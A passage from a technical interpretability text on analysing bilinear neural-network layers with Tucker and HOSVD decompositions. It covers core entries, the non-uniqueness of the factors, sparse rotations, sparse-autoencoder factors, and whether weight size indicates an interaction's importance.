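∂²tₐ/∂z_b∂z_c = 2G(a, b, c)

The right-hand side does not contain z, so when z_c rises by one, the sensitivity to z_b changes by 2G(a, b, c) at every input. The formula also holds when b and c are the same coordinate.

In the three-input layer, y₁ = 3√2 s·x₃. Raising s by one raises y₁ by 21.2 when x₃ is 5 and by 25.5 when x₃ is 6. The difference is 4.24, twice the core entry of 2.12, and it would be the same if x₃ went from 100 to 101.

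We can check an entry by running the layer on four inputs: any input x, x plus column b of C, x plus column c of C, and x plus both columns. The output along a for x plus both columns, minus the outputs along a for x plus each column alone, plus the output along a for x, equals 2G(a, b, c) exactly. This works because the columns of C are orthonormal, so adding column b raises z_b by one and leaves the other latent coordinates unchanged. All third derivatives are zero, so the layer has no interactions among three or more coordinates.

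The same calculation is of little use for a ReLU layer. The layer is linear between its kinks, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. All of its interactions come from the kinks, and the result of a four-run check would depend on the starting input.

### Statistical dependence and concepts

In statistics, an interaction usually means that the effect of one variable on an outcome depends on another, as estimated from a sample. More loosely, it means any dependence between variables. Both quantities can change with the sample, but a core entry changes only if the weights or the chosen directions do. It can therefore be large for two coordinates that never occur together in practice, or zero for two that always do.

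*tensorFM* (2026) describes a prediction model with an explicit tensor of interactions among fields, which are groups of input features. The learned interaction strengths had a correlation of only 0.40 with mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, in the training data. This is weak evidence of how far interaction strength and statistical dependence can diverge, because the model isn't a bilinear layer and the low correlation could also mean that it learned some of the dependencies badly.

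Some interpretability methods also use the word "interaction" for a mixture of weights and data. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks weight matrices into subcomponents and scores each pair by the product of how strongly both connect to the same neurons and how often both are important and have large activations at the same position in a text. The score uses absolute values, so it doesn't distinguish two subcomponents that reinforce each other from two that cancel. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) takes the overlap between the direction one component writes and the direction a later one reads, and multiplies it by an average over a corpus. Both scores estimate how much a pair matters in a particular body of text, whereas a core entry is the effect a pair of coordinates would have if both were present.

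A core entry supports only a narrow causal claim, that intervening on the layer's input along two columns of C changes the layer's output by the amount the core gives. To make a claim about concepts, such as "negation reverses sentiment", we also need evidence that the columns represent those concepts and that later parts of the model use the output direction.

A large weight isn't evidence that a connection is meaningful. *Circuit Insights* (2025) examines a feature that activates on variants of the word "all". The tokens with the strongest weight connections to it were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated to its behaviour. An earlier feature also had a visible weight connection to it, and that feature contributed when the model processed a prompt containing "all". So the weights included a meaningful connection, but selecting tokens by weight size gave meaningless ones.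 These were connections between single features rather than entries for pairs, but ranking pairs by the size of their entries could have the same problem.

### Moving the origin

Activations in a trained network are rarely centred on zero, so an analyst may prefer to measure each latent coordinate from its mean. Write z = m + d, where m holds the means and d the deviations. Substituting gives

tₐ = Σ G(a, b, c) m_b m_c + 2 Σ G(a, b, c) m_c d_b + Σ G(a, b, c) d_b d_c

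where each sum runs over b and c. The last term has the same core entries as before, so the interactions don't depend on where we put the origin. The middle term is new. It is linear in the deviations, and the coefficient of d_b is 2 Σ_c G(a, b, c) m_c, the sensitivity to z_b at the mean. The first term is a constant.

Suppose x₃ in the three-input layer has a mean of 2, and write x₃ = 2 + d. Then y₁ = 6√2 s + 3√2 s·d. The interaction between s and x₃ has the same coefficient whether x₃ is measured from zero or from its mean, but s has an effect of its own on y₁ only when x₃ is measured from its mean. If x₃ rarely moves far from 2, y₁ is approximately linear in s, even though its slice of the core contains only an interaction.

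Biases in the layer add linear and constant terms, which don't change the second derivatives. If the tensor includes the biases, keeping the constant input as a separate coordinate prevents linear terms from looking like interactions.

### Reading a slice

An analyst usually starts by picking an output direction and working out what it does. In a classifier, the entries of A's column show which classes the direction raises and which it lowers. In a late layer of a language model, the analyst can multiply the column by the unembedding matrix, which turns activations into scores for tokens. The slice of the core for that direction is a small symmetric matrix, and its largest entries show which pairs of columns of C to interpret. For an image model, the analyst can often display these columns as pictures. For a language model, the analyst will probably have to look for texts in which the latent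 coordinate is large, which requires data as well as weights.

This way of reading a core is older than neural-network interpretability. The preprint of Kolda and Bader's survey (2008) describes DEDICOM, a related model for trade between countries. It sorts countries into groups and writes the table of exports as ARAᵀ, where A gives each country's participation in each group and R gives the exports from one group to another. The interaction matrix of one output direction has the same form, CGₐCᵀ, where Gₐ is a slice of the core. This matrix describes pairs of inputs instead of pairs of countries, and Gₐ is symmetric, whereas exports have a direction. Trade analysts sometimes ignore the diagonal of the table because a country doesn't export to itself, but this would be a mistake for a bilinear layer because the squared inputs are part of the output.

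For cores fitted to data, *A general algorithm for obtaining simple structure of core arrays* (Andersson and Henrion, 1999) recommends looking at the squared entries, which give the relative importance of each combination of factors in explaining the variability of the data. In the best case, a few entries are very large and the analyst can concentrate on them. No combination stands out in the worst case, where all entries are equal, although rotating the factors may simplify the core (see the next section).

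When the tensor contains weights, the squared entries instead measure shares of the tensor's squared size. In the three-input layer, the pair s and x₃ accounts for 9 of the core's total of 13, or 69%. The pair's share of the variation in the layer's outputs depends on the inputs and could be anywhere from nothing to nearly everything.

Before naming a large off-diagonal entry, the analyst should look at the two diagonal entries for the same coordinates. The table gives the output for several combinations when each coordinate is 0 or 1. When both coordinates are 0, the output is always 0.

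| G(a, b, b) | G(a, c, c) | G(a, b, c) | Only b present | Only c present | Both present | Resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | b AND c |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | b AND NOT c |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | b OR c |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | b XOR c (one but not both) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | square of the sum |

"b AND NOT c" and "b OR c" both have an off-diagonal entry of −0.5 and differ only on the diagonal. A gate that outputs 1 when both coordinates are absent needs a constant term, which requires biases.

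A positive off-diagonal entry with small diagonal entries resembles an AND, because each coordinate has little effect alone but the two together raise the output. But the layer multiplies the coordinates without applying a threshold, so a coordinate that is far more active than usual can raise the output by itself even if its diagonal entry is small. For example, with diagonal entries of 0.1 and an off-diagonal entry of 0.5, the output is 1.2 when both coordinates are 1, and 2.5 when one is 5 and the other is 0.

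The AND interpretation also requires non-negative coordinates, because the first row of the table gives 1 again when both are −1. The latent coordinates from an HOSVD normally take both signs, so a positive off-diagonal entry means only that the output rises when the signs agree.

### Supplying the factors

The activations of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are non-negative and its directions often have names, so it is attractive to use those directions as the factors instead of computing factors from the tensor. Pearce and colleagues did this with two SAEs, one trained on the layer's inputs and one on its outputs, and in this way found a circuit that resembles an AND between negation and sentiment.

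An SAE has two sets of directions. Its decoder directions are the vectors that it adds up to rebuild an activation, and its encoder directions are the ones that it uses to measure how active each feature is. The input side of the core needs decoder directions, because the input is a sum of them. The output side needs encoder directions, because the question is how active each output feature becomes. If the columns of D are the input SAE's decoder directions and the rows of E are the output SAE's encoder directions, the supplied core is

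G̃(a, b, c) = Σ E(a, o) D(i, b) D(j, c) B(o, i, j)

where the sum runs over o, i and j. This is the same projection that gives the HOSVD core, with different matrices, and each index now refers to a feature that someone can look up. If f_b is the activation of input feature b, then output feature a has activation ReLU(Σ G̃(a, b, c) f_b f_c), provided that the input SAE rebuilds x perfectly. In their experiments the SAEs also kept only the 30 most active features, so whether an output feature survives depends on its competitors as well, and the pairwise sum describes only its score before that selection.

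A dictionary usually has more directions than the space has dimensions, which makes the supplied core larger than the original tensor B. With 512 inputs and outputs and four times as many features on each side, the core has about 8.6 billion entries, while B has 134 million. Few of the core's entries matter for any one input. If 30 input features are active, each output feature depends on their 30 squares and 435 pairwise products.

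The entries of such a core aren't independent. Take a layer with two inputs that computes x₁x₂, and a dictionary with three features: one along x₁, one along x₂, and one halfway between them. The core entry for the first two is 0.5. But the third feature has an entry of 0.5 with itself and about 0.35 with each of the others, only because its direction overlaps with theirs. Each entry is still correct, since the mixed second derivative along any two feature directions equals 2G̃(a, b, c), but a large entry no longer shows that the layer computes that pair's interaction separately. This kind of overlap may explain some odd bigrams with large diagonal entries in the one-layer language model, which had 4,096 tokens in 1,024 dimensions. Pearce and colleagues suggest noise or the low rank of the interaction matrices as causes.

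Each slice on the output side is correct by itself, but adding up the slices along the original directions would count similar features several times. Pearce and colleagues therefore rebuild B from the slices using the pseudo-inverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse that corrects for the overlap.

SAEs also rebuild activations only approximately, whereas Sharkey's derivation of feature interactions assumes an exact sum. Write x = Σ f_b d_b + r, where d_b is column b of D and r is the part that the SAE misses. If Qₐ is the interaction matrix for encoder direction a, the score of output feature a is

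Σ G̃(a, b, c) f_b f_c + 2 Σ_b f_b (d_bᵀQₐr) + rᵀQₐr

The second term pairs every active feature with the missing part, r. The core contains no entry for this term, which could be large. In a 335-million-parameter model, the best of five SAEs that Pearce and colleagues trained on one layer's output had a normalised squared error of 0.15. An input SAE with the same error would leave an r about 40% as long as the activation.

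Computing G̃ requires only the weights once D and E are given, but D and E come from training on activations. The result is therefore not strictly weight-only, and a behaviour that the dataset never triggers may have no feature in the core. Training time can also make a large difference. The five SAEs differed only in how long they trained, and their reconstruction errors were all between 0.15 and 0.17. When Pearce and colleagues approximated each output feature's activation with the two largest eigenvectors of its interaction matrix, the average correlation with the real activation was 0.17 for the SAE trained for the shortest time and 0.59 for the one trained for the longest, although the layer's weights were the same.

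## Does the layer determine its factors and core uniquely?

A core entry gives the effect of two columns of C on one column of A, so its meaning depends on which columns the decomposition uses. The layer doesn't determine these columns, because every weight tensor has infinitely many Tucker decompositions that reproduce it equally well, with different columns and core entries. This change-of-basis freedom is the main obstacle to treating a core as a list of the layer's interactions.

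### Mixing the columns

Write Gₐ for the core slice of output direction a. The interaction matrix of output o is then C(Σₐ A(o, a)Gₐ)Cᵀ. Take any invertible matrix T with one row and one column per latent coordinate. Replace C with CT, which makes each new column a mixture of the old ones, and replace every slice Gₐ with T⁻¹Gₐ(T⁻¹)ᵀ. Because T and T⁻¹ cancel on both sides,

(CT) T⁻¹Gₐ(T⁻¹)ᵀ (CT)ᵀ = CGₐCᵀ

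Every interaction matrix is unchanged, so B is too. Similarly, for the output mode, we can replace A with AS for any invertible S and compensate by mixing the slices with S⁻¹. *Overview of Constrained PARAFAC Models* (2014) gives this argument for tensors with any number of modes, and notes that constraints on the core or the factors can restore uniqueness.

The argument also applies to truncated decompositions. Mixing the columns leaves the approximation of B unchanged, so we can't use the approximation error to choose between mixtures.

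Requiring C to have orthonormal columns removes part of the freedom. CT then has orthonormal columns only when TᵀT is the identity, so T must be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. We can no longer stretch the columns or change the angles between them, but we can still rotate them all together. With 100 latent coordinates, a rotation has 4,950 free angles.

### The same layer in two sets of coordinates

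Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

y₁ = x₁x₂ and y₂ = ½(x₁² − x₂²)

In these coordinates, x₁ and x₂ interact in y₁ and don't interact in y₂. Now rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, with u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Multiplying out gives

y₁ = ½(u² − v²) and y₂ = uv

The two coordinates now interact only in y₂ instead of only in y₁, even though the layer's outputs are the same for every input. At angles between 0 and 45 degrees, both outputs contain squares and a product.

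HOSVD doesn't single out one of these versions. The interaction matrix of y₁ has 0.5 in its two off-diagonal positions, and that of y₂ has 0.5 and −0.5 on its diagonal. Each squares to ¼ of the identity matrix, so the input-mode Gram matrix M is ½ of the identity. Its two eigenvalues are equal, so every direction in the plane is an eigenvector. A program will still return a pair of axes, but which pair depends on the details of its algorithm or on rounding error. Tripling the weights of y₁ would make the two output-mode eigenvalues different, but M would still be a multiple of the identity, so the input axes would still not be unique.

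A near tie is also a problem, because a small change in the weights can change which factors HOSVD returns. If we raise the coefficient of x₁² in y₂ from 0.50 to 0.51, HOSVD returns x₁ and x₂. If we raise the coefficient of u² in y₁ from 0.50 to 0.51 instead, it returns u and v. These two layers compute nearly the same function, and a little more training could turn one into the other, but the interaction appears under a different output in each core.

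### What all exact decompositions share

The layer determines the multilinear rank and one subspace per mode, leaving only the freedom to mix within those subspaces. In an exact decomposition, every column of the input unfolding is a combination of the columns of C. If C has only as many columns as the rank requires, its columns span the same subspace as the unfolding's columns. Any two such matrices C are therefore bases of the same subspace and differ by an invertible T. Once chosen, the bases determine the core. *Efficient Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* (2014) likewise states that unconstrained Tucker decompositions "essentially only estimate a subspace of each mode".

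The layer also determines some properties of each output. Mixing the inputs changes the eigenvalues of an output's small interaction matrix, but not how many are positive or how many are negative. In the example, each output has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, so no mixing can turn either output into a sum of squares. If we allow only rotations, the singular values of every unfolding also stay the same.

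Trained weights are noisy, so the shared subspace of a trained layer is probably the whole input space, which tells us very little. We have to truncate to get a smaller one, and HOSVD's leading subspace is well defined only if the last singular value it keeps is larger than the first it drops. Ties among the values it keeps don't matter, because they affect only the axes within the subspace.

When all the singular values of a mode are distinct, HOSVD also fixes the axes, up to sign. The same axes can also come from a Tucker model fitted another way. *Smooth tensor decomposition with application to ambulatory blood pressure monitoring data* (2025) fits a Tucker model, then applies the SVD to unfoldings of its core. Rotating the factors by the resulting singular vectors puts the decomposition into HOSVD form. The same step works for a bilinear layer and takes little compute because the core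 is small. Two analysts who start from different rotations of the same decomposition will therefore get the same axes if no singular values tie.

### Are the directions with the largest weights features?

HOSVD's axes may not be features even if they are reproducible, because HOSVD ranks directions by the size of their slices, which makes sense for compression. It would also find features if they met certain conditions, which we can derive from the Gram matrix M.

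HOSVD returns a set of features as its axes only if M is diagonal in those features. The features must be perpendicular, and for any two features p and q, the sum of B(o, p, k)B(o, q, k) over all outputs o and partners k must be zero. Two features therefore cannot both interact with the same partner in the same output unless other terms in the sum cancel their contribution. There is no obvious reason a trained network would meet this condition. For example, two negation words might both interact with positive sentiment and push the same output down.

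A layer with a single output shows what happens when the condition fails. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are features and the layer computes y = x₁² + x₁x₂. Both features have x₁ as a partner. M is the square of the only interaction matrix, so the columns of C are that matrix's eigenvectors, and HOSVD gives

y = 1.21a² − 0.21b², with a = 0.92x₁ + 0.38x₂ and b = 0.38x₁ − 0.92x₂

The singular values are far apart, so the axes are stable, but neither axis is a feature and the core contains no interaction between them. The core of a layer with a single output never contains such interactions, because eigenvectors diagonalise the layer's interaction matrix.

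The axes also depend on the units of the inputs. Suppose we measure x₂ in units ten times larger, so that x₂ = 10t and y = x₁² + 10x₁t. The function hasn't changed, but the leading direction is now 0.74x₁ + 0.67t, which is 0.74x₁ + 0.067x₂ in the old units. Similar rescaling occurs in many transformers, which multiply each coordinate by a learned number just before an MLP layer. An analyst can either leave those numbers outside the layer or absorb them into W and V, and the two choices give different HOSVD axes for the same model.

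So large weights along a direction show that the layer is sensitive to it in the chosen units. This is a reason to examine the direction, but the ranking doesn't show whether the direction corresponds to something a person can name.

### "Not directly interpretable"

Tarasov and colleagues are more critical of Tucker decomposition in general. They write that its factor vectors and core values are "not directly interpretable" because they are not unique, unlike those of the CP decomposition, which is unique under certain conditions. They add that requiring orthogonal factors narrows the possible solutions but doesn't leave only one, and that stronger uniqueness requires distinct singular values and an agreed convention.

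The verdict is correct for a decomposition used as the software returns it. An analyst can't name the factor columns and list the largest core entries as the layer's interactions, because another equally good decomposition would give a different list. Comparing the cores of two trained models entry by entry also requires aligning their axes first.

Although the decomposition isn't unique, each core entry is a checkable fact about the layer once we state the factor columns. It equals half the second derivative of the output along those columns. In the two-input example, x₁ and x₂ interact in y₁ but u and v don't, and both statements are true because they describe different pairs of directions. Different choices of factors therefore give different true statements about the layer, and we need an assumption about the features, or information outside the tensor, to prefer some of them.

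### More features than dimensions

Requiring orthonormal factors assumes that feature directions are perpendicular, which is probably false. Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, using overlapping directions (superposition). An n-dimensional space can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so orthonormal factors can't include every feature.

Overlap causes trouble even when there are few features. Suppose a layer has two outputs, y₁ = (d₁·x)² and y₂ = (d₂·x)², where d₁ and d₂ are unit vectors 60 degrees apart. Each output depends on one direction, and neither combines the two. HOSVD returns a, the coordinate along the bisector of d₁ and d₂, and b, the coordinate along their difference. On the output side it returns the sum and the difference of the outputs:

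(y₁ + y₂)/√2 = 1.06a² + 0.35b² and (y₁ − y₂)/√2 = 1.22ab

HOSVD has split each original direction between two columns, and the core contains an interaction absent from the original description. If we truncate to one input direction, only a remains, so the two outputs become identical and the two directions merge into one.

An oblique decomposition, with d₁ and d₂ as the columns of C, would avoid the problem. The change-of-basis freedom allows this decomposition, but the orthonormal convention excludes it. But if a third output depends on a third direction in the same plane, even an oblique decomposition with the minimal number of columns has only two columns for three directions. Adding a third column to C makes its columns linearly dependent, because they all lie in a plane, so many different cores reproduce the same B even after we fix the factors.

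Some evidence suggests that this kind of overlap is common. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) often found non-orthogonal directions sharing the same subspace of a language model's activations. They also argue that methods based on rank miss much of a network's structure, because its representations usually span all the available dimensions.

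### Rotating to a sparse core

Psychologists faced the same problem with Tucker's model long before it was applied to neural networks. Kiers, ten Berge and Rocci (1997), in *Uniqueness of Three-Mode Factor Models with Sparse Cores*, called the freedom to choose among equivalent factors and cores "a serious problem, that has no clear-cut solution". The usual response is to choose the factors that make the core as simple as possible, so that only a few combinations of directions need interpreting. This assumes that the true features interact sparsely.

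*Three-Mode Orthomax Rotation* (Kiers, 1997) does this with rotations. Quartimax, one member of the orthomax family, maximises the sum of the fourth powers of the entries. A rotation leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so the sum of fourth powers is largest when a few large entries account for most of the sum of squares. The approach can emphasise some modes more than others. Another algorithm, SIMPLIMAX (Kiers, 1998), can also rotate only some of the modes. This suits a classifier, whose outputs already have names and shouldn't be mixed.

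The result depends on the rotation criterion. In ordinary factor analysis, *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* (2025) derives a condition for when some rotation can achieve a perfect simple structure, in which each row of the factor matrix has at most one nonzero entry. In its simulations, quartimax gave more interpretable factors than varimax, the default in many statistical packages. These results are about factor matrices rather than cores, but they are a reason not to simply trust the software's default criterion.

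In the two-input example, preferring a sparse core only partly settles the choice of input axes. If we keep y₁ and y₂ as the outputs, quartimax gives x₁, x₂ and u, v the same score. It scores every angle in between lower, because a core with both squares and products in each output is less concentrated. If the outputs can rotate too, quartimax can't rule out any input axes, because rotating the inputs by any angle and the outputs by twice that angle leaves this layer's core unchanged.

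However, Kiers and colleagues prove that certain patterns of zeros in a 3 × 3 × 3 core make the factors unique, up to the order and scale of their columns. The three entries whose indices are all equal are free, the 18 with exactly two equal indices are zero, and the six with three different indices can each be free or zero. The theorem still applies if two modes share a factor matrix, so it covers bilinear layers. In such a layer, the first output direction can depend only on z₁² and z₂z₃, the second on z₂² and z₁z₃, and the third on z₃² and z₁z₂. This is a strict requirement, since it prevents the first output direction from depending on z₂² or z₁z₂, for example.

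Such patterns can fit real data well. Kiers and colleagues took a 3 × 3 × 3 core from an earlier study in which 40 people rated 15 television shows on 16 scales. A model with only the three equal-index terms accounted for 93.8% of the core's squared size, and adding two more of the 27 possible terms raised this to 98.9%. The two extra terms related humour to sensitive shows and sensitivity to funny shows, mainly for one type of viewer.

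Zeros in the core can also be an artefact of the algebra. Rocci and ten Berge (2002), in *Transforming Three-Way Arrays to Maximal Simplicity*, show that invertible mixing can generally reduce a 3 × 3 × 2 array, with 18 entries, to at most five nonzero ones. They also describe an earlier result that reduces 3 × 3 × 8 arrays from 72 entries to 10 nonzero ones. These reductions don't depend on the data, so finding such a core isn't evidence about the data. But they note that mixing can't always reduce a 5 × 5 × 3 array to the five nonzero entries of one published core, so that core's sparsity is a real finding.

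Their methods mix the two input modes separately, whereas a bilinear layer needs the same C for both. Small cores still have the same problem. Apart from special cases, invertible mixing reduces the outputs of any layer with two latent coordinates and two output directions to one of two pairs, either p² and q², or pq and ½(p² − q²). An analyst could therefore find that "each output squares its own feature" in many layers with random weights.

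Sparsity is better evidence of structure when the core is large. With 100 directions per mode, T and S together have 20,000 free numbers, while a symmetric core has 505,000 distinct entries. Except in cores with special structure, mixing can't create more zeros than it has free numbers, so at least 96% of a random core's entries would stay nonzero. If rotation left only a tenth of the entries in a trained layer's core nonzero, that would be good evidence of structure in the layer. A sensible control would be to apply the same procedure to a random core of the same size.

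A sparser core can also make the factors harder to tell apart. Rocci and ten Berge cite an example by Takashi Murakami in which the factor columns become nearly parallel as the core approaches extreme simplicity. Requiring orthonormal columns would prevent this, but would also exclude the overlapping features that made oblique mixing attractive.

### Other ways to choose the axes

Another remedy is to require factors without negative entries. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* (Saha, Barbarino and Gillis, 2025) proves that such a decomposition is unique if its factors are also sparse enough and the core meets certain rank conditions. The core can have negative entries, which is essential for a bilinear layer because interactions can lower an output. One of the sparsity conditions, separability, requires each column of a factor to have a nonzero entry in a row where all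 the other columns are zero.

In the two-input example, non-negativity excludes v, which has a negative entry, but it allows many other pairs of columns, such as (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1). Adding separability leaves only x₁ and x₂, which is correct if the features are the original coordinates rather than u and v. Whether non-negativity is a suitable constraint therefore depends on the coordinates in which we impose it. It is plausible for pixels, where a feature might be a patch of bright points. Because pixel intensities are also non-negative, the constraint would make the latent coordinates non-negative, as an AND interpretation requires. In a language model, the sign of an activation along one coordinate usually has no such meaning.

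Independent component analysis runs the network on many inputs and rotates the axes until the latent coordinates are as statistically independent as possible. If x₁ and x₂ in the example are independent, and each is usually 0 and occasionally 1, then u and v are dependent, because u is zero only when v is, and the method recovers x₁ and x₂. But if x₁ and x₂ have independent Gaussian distributions of equal variance, u and v are independent too, and the method can't distinguish the two pairs. Because it assumes that features are independent, it also fails when they tend to occur together, as the features of ordinary text often do. The method uses activations, so the resulting axes no longer depend on the weights alone.

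The last option is to supply the axes from outside, as described in the previous section. Pearce and colleagues use HOSVD only when they have features for neither the inputs nor the outputs. Fixing only the outputs doesn't make the core unique, as the two-input example shows, because the inputs can still rotate. Fixing both determines every entry, but a different dictionary of features would give a different core. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

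### Stable subspaces and unstable atoms

If the subspaces are fixed but the axes within them are not, separately trained models should have more similar subspaces than axes. In the closest experiment to date, Dooms and colleagues trained autoencoders built from bilinear layers on activations of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model with 1,024-dimensional activations. Each autoencoder has 8,192 units, called atoms, and each atom is a quadratic function of the activation. The autoencoder must reconstruct all pairwise products of the activation's coordinates from the values of its atoms. This lets researchers compare two autoencoders exactly from their weights, without running them on any data.

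The comparison uses two measures. The first compares the autoencoders as wholes. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025), an earlier version of the work, defines it on the complete map from input products to reconstructed products, which doesn't change when the atoms rotate among themselves. The second measures how similar the individual atoms are, after pairing each atom of one autoencoder with an atom of the other in the best possible matching.

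In the 2026 experiment, autoencoders with similar sparsity were more than 90% similar overall, but their individual atoms were only 15% to 50% similar. An autoencoder's 8,192 atoms can cover less than 2% of the 524,800 dimensions in the space of symmetric pairwise products, so two autoencoders could easily have covered different parts of it and had low overall similarity. When autoencoders had different restrictions on their atoms, the individual atoms were even less similar, but overall similarity was still high.

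These autoencoders differed in the strength of a penalty that favours sparse activations, but not in their random starting points. The penalty is supposed to influence which atoms emerge, so some disagreement between atoms is unsurprising. The 2025 version varied the random seed, on the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and found more than 99% agreement between whole autoencoders. For individual atoms, it again varied only the penalty and found similarities of 0.5 to 0.6. These scores are closer to agreement than they look, because the atoms overlap and even an autoencoder compared with itself scored only 0.65 to 0.8 under this version of the measure.

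It is also indirect evidence about Tucker decomposition, because the autoencoders model a network's activations, whereas a Tucker decomposition factors the weights of one layer. Repeating the comparison with the factor matrices of bilinear layers from several training runs would be a more direct test. Pearce and colleagues found that the leading eigenvectors of small image classifiers are fairly consistent across runs, but in those classifiers the digit classes had already fixed the output directions.

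Dooms and Gauderis conclude that the consistency of the whole matters more than the consistency of the atoms. They point out that we rarely insist on aligning bases in linear models, because our tools give the same results in any basis. The 2026 paper similarly suggests asking which decomposition is more interpretable, at a competitive reconstruction error, instead of which one is true. This is a good answer for questions about the whole tensor, such as whether two layers compute the same function or whether a backdoor has changed one of them. But "these two features interact" is a claim about particular axes, and a method that doesn't single out those axes can't support it.

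## Can the weights alone say which interactions matter?

Once an analyst has chosen a set of axes, every core entry has a definite value, but that value alone doesn't determine how much an interaction matters. The pair of coordinates b and c adds 2G(a, b, c) z_b z_c to the output along direction a, so its effect also depends on how large the two coordinates are and how often they are active together. Sorting the entries by size and interpreting the largest is the obvious next step, but it ignores both of these factors.

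For example, an entry of 5 between a coordinate active only in Python code and one active only in recipes never adds anything to the output if no text contains both. An entry of 0.1 between two coordinates that both equal 10 on a fifth of all inputs adds 2 × 0.1 × 10 × 10 = 20 on those inputs. Ranking by squared weight puts the first entry above the second, because its squared weight is 2,500 times larger. But averaged over all inputs, the first entry's squared contribution is 0 and the second's is 80.

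In general, the mean squared contribution of an off-diagonal pair is 4G(a, b, c)² times the average of z_b²z_c². The first factor comes from the weights, but computing the second requires data or an assumption about the inputs.

### Large weights with little effect

Training does not directly remove useless entries. The gradient of the loss with respect to G(a, b, c) is an average over inputs in which every term contains the product z_b z_c, so it is zero if the two coordinates are never both nonzero on the same input. The entry's value is then a by-product of what the hidden units compute for other pairs of coordinates. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training, can't remove the entry without also weakening the interactions between those other pairs.

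The evidence on this problem comes from simpler connections, between one feature and another, in models without bilinear layers. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained small networks to pass many features through few dimensions. Features that share dimensions get useless connections between them, which they call interference weights. In one experiment, the features came in two sets of 100 that were never active at the same time. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative, probably because the outputs pass through a ReLU, so a negative weight does no harm to a feature that should be off anyway. Olah and his co-authors describe these results as preliminary.

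Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on real text. They rewrote the model as about 331 million connections among tokens, positions, learned features and output scores, and estimated how much each connection changes the model's predictions over about 537 million tokens. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. This connection makes the predictions slightly worse, and its effect is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective connections from "IN".

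Size is sometimes a good guide to which connections matter. For a feature that detects Chinese text, the largest connections lead to Chinese punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these do improve the predictions. Over the whole model, though, effect was the better guide. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing the smallest connections instead raised it more at every level of pruning.

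A core entry needs two active inputs, while these connections need only one, so an entry's size is probably a worse guide to its effect than a connection's size is. But measuring effects may not produce a short list of important interactions either. In a random sample of connections, Turner and colleagues estimated that nearly half help the model at least slightly. They suspect that a better choice of axes would simplify the model more than a better way of scoring the weights would.

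### What ranking by squared weight assumes

Squared weights are the right measure for one distribution of inputs, the standard Gaussian, whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Let Q be the interaction matrix of an output direction, with eigenvalues λᵢ. The components gᵢ of the input along Q's eigenvectors are also standard Gaussian, and the output is Σᵢ λᵢgᵢ².

To find the mean square of the output, we square this sum and average. The mean of gᵢ⁴ is 3, so each eigenvalue contributes 3λᵢ². The mean of gᵢ²gⱼ² is 1 for two different components, so each ordered pair contributes λᵢλⱼ. Regrouping the terms gives

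mean of (xᵀQx)² = 2‖Q‖² + (tr Q)²

where ‖Q‖² is the sum of Q's squared entries and tr Q, the trace, is the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is also the average output. The second term is therefore the square of the average, and the first term, 2‖Q‖², is the variance.

Two matrices with the same Frobenius norm can produce outputs with different mean squares. The matrix diag(1, 1) computes x₁² + x₂², and diag(1, −1) computes x₁² − x₂². Both have ‖Q‖² = 2, but the mean squares of their outputs are 8 and 4. Both outputs have variance 4, so the difference comes from the first output's average of 2. Whether to count that average depends on the question, because a constant shift doesn't help distinguish inputs but does affect what later layers receive.

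Ranking by squared weight means ranking by how much the output would vary if the inputs were standard Gaussian noise. HOSVD rests on the same assumption. For such inputs, the covariance of two outputs is twice the inner product of their interaction matrices, so the columns of A are the principal components of the layer's outputs, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. The mean outer product of the outputs' gradients, summed over outputs, is four times the input-mode Gram matrix M, so the columns of C are the input directions to which the outputs are most sensitive on average.

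Real activations can reverse the ranking of interactions that holds for Gaussian inputs. With standard Gaussian coordinates, a diagonal entry g contributes a mean square of 3g², and an off-diagonal entry g contributes a larger one, 4g². If the coordinates are instead two independent features that each equal 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 otherwise, the diagonal entry adds g on 1% of inputs, for a mean square of 0.01g². The off-diagonal entry adds 2g, but only on the 0.01% of inputs where both features are active, so its mean square is 0.0004g², which is 25 times smaller.

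### Correcting for covariance

If the coordinates have unequal variances or are correlated, we can correct for this with their covariance matrix Σ. Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance Σ have the form x = Σ^½g, where g is standard Gaussian. The output is then gᵀ(Σ^½QΣ^½)g, so the same formula holds with Σ^½QΣ^½ in place of Q. We get a covariance-weighted HOSVD by running the usual procedure with WΣ^½ and VΣ^½ in place of W and V.

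The correction can be large. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The mean square of x₁² + x₂² rises from 8 to 11.24, while that of x₁² − x₂² falls from 4 to 0.76, because the two squares are usually close to each other. The ratio between the two mean squares grows from 2 to about 15.

Estimating Σ requires activations, so the analysis no longer uses the weights alone. It still has to estimate much less from the data than a sparse autoencoder does, since the covariance of 512 inputs has only 131,328 distinct entries. If the activations aren't centred on zero, the analyst also has to include the linear terms that appear when the origin moves to the mean.

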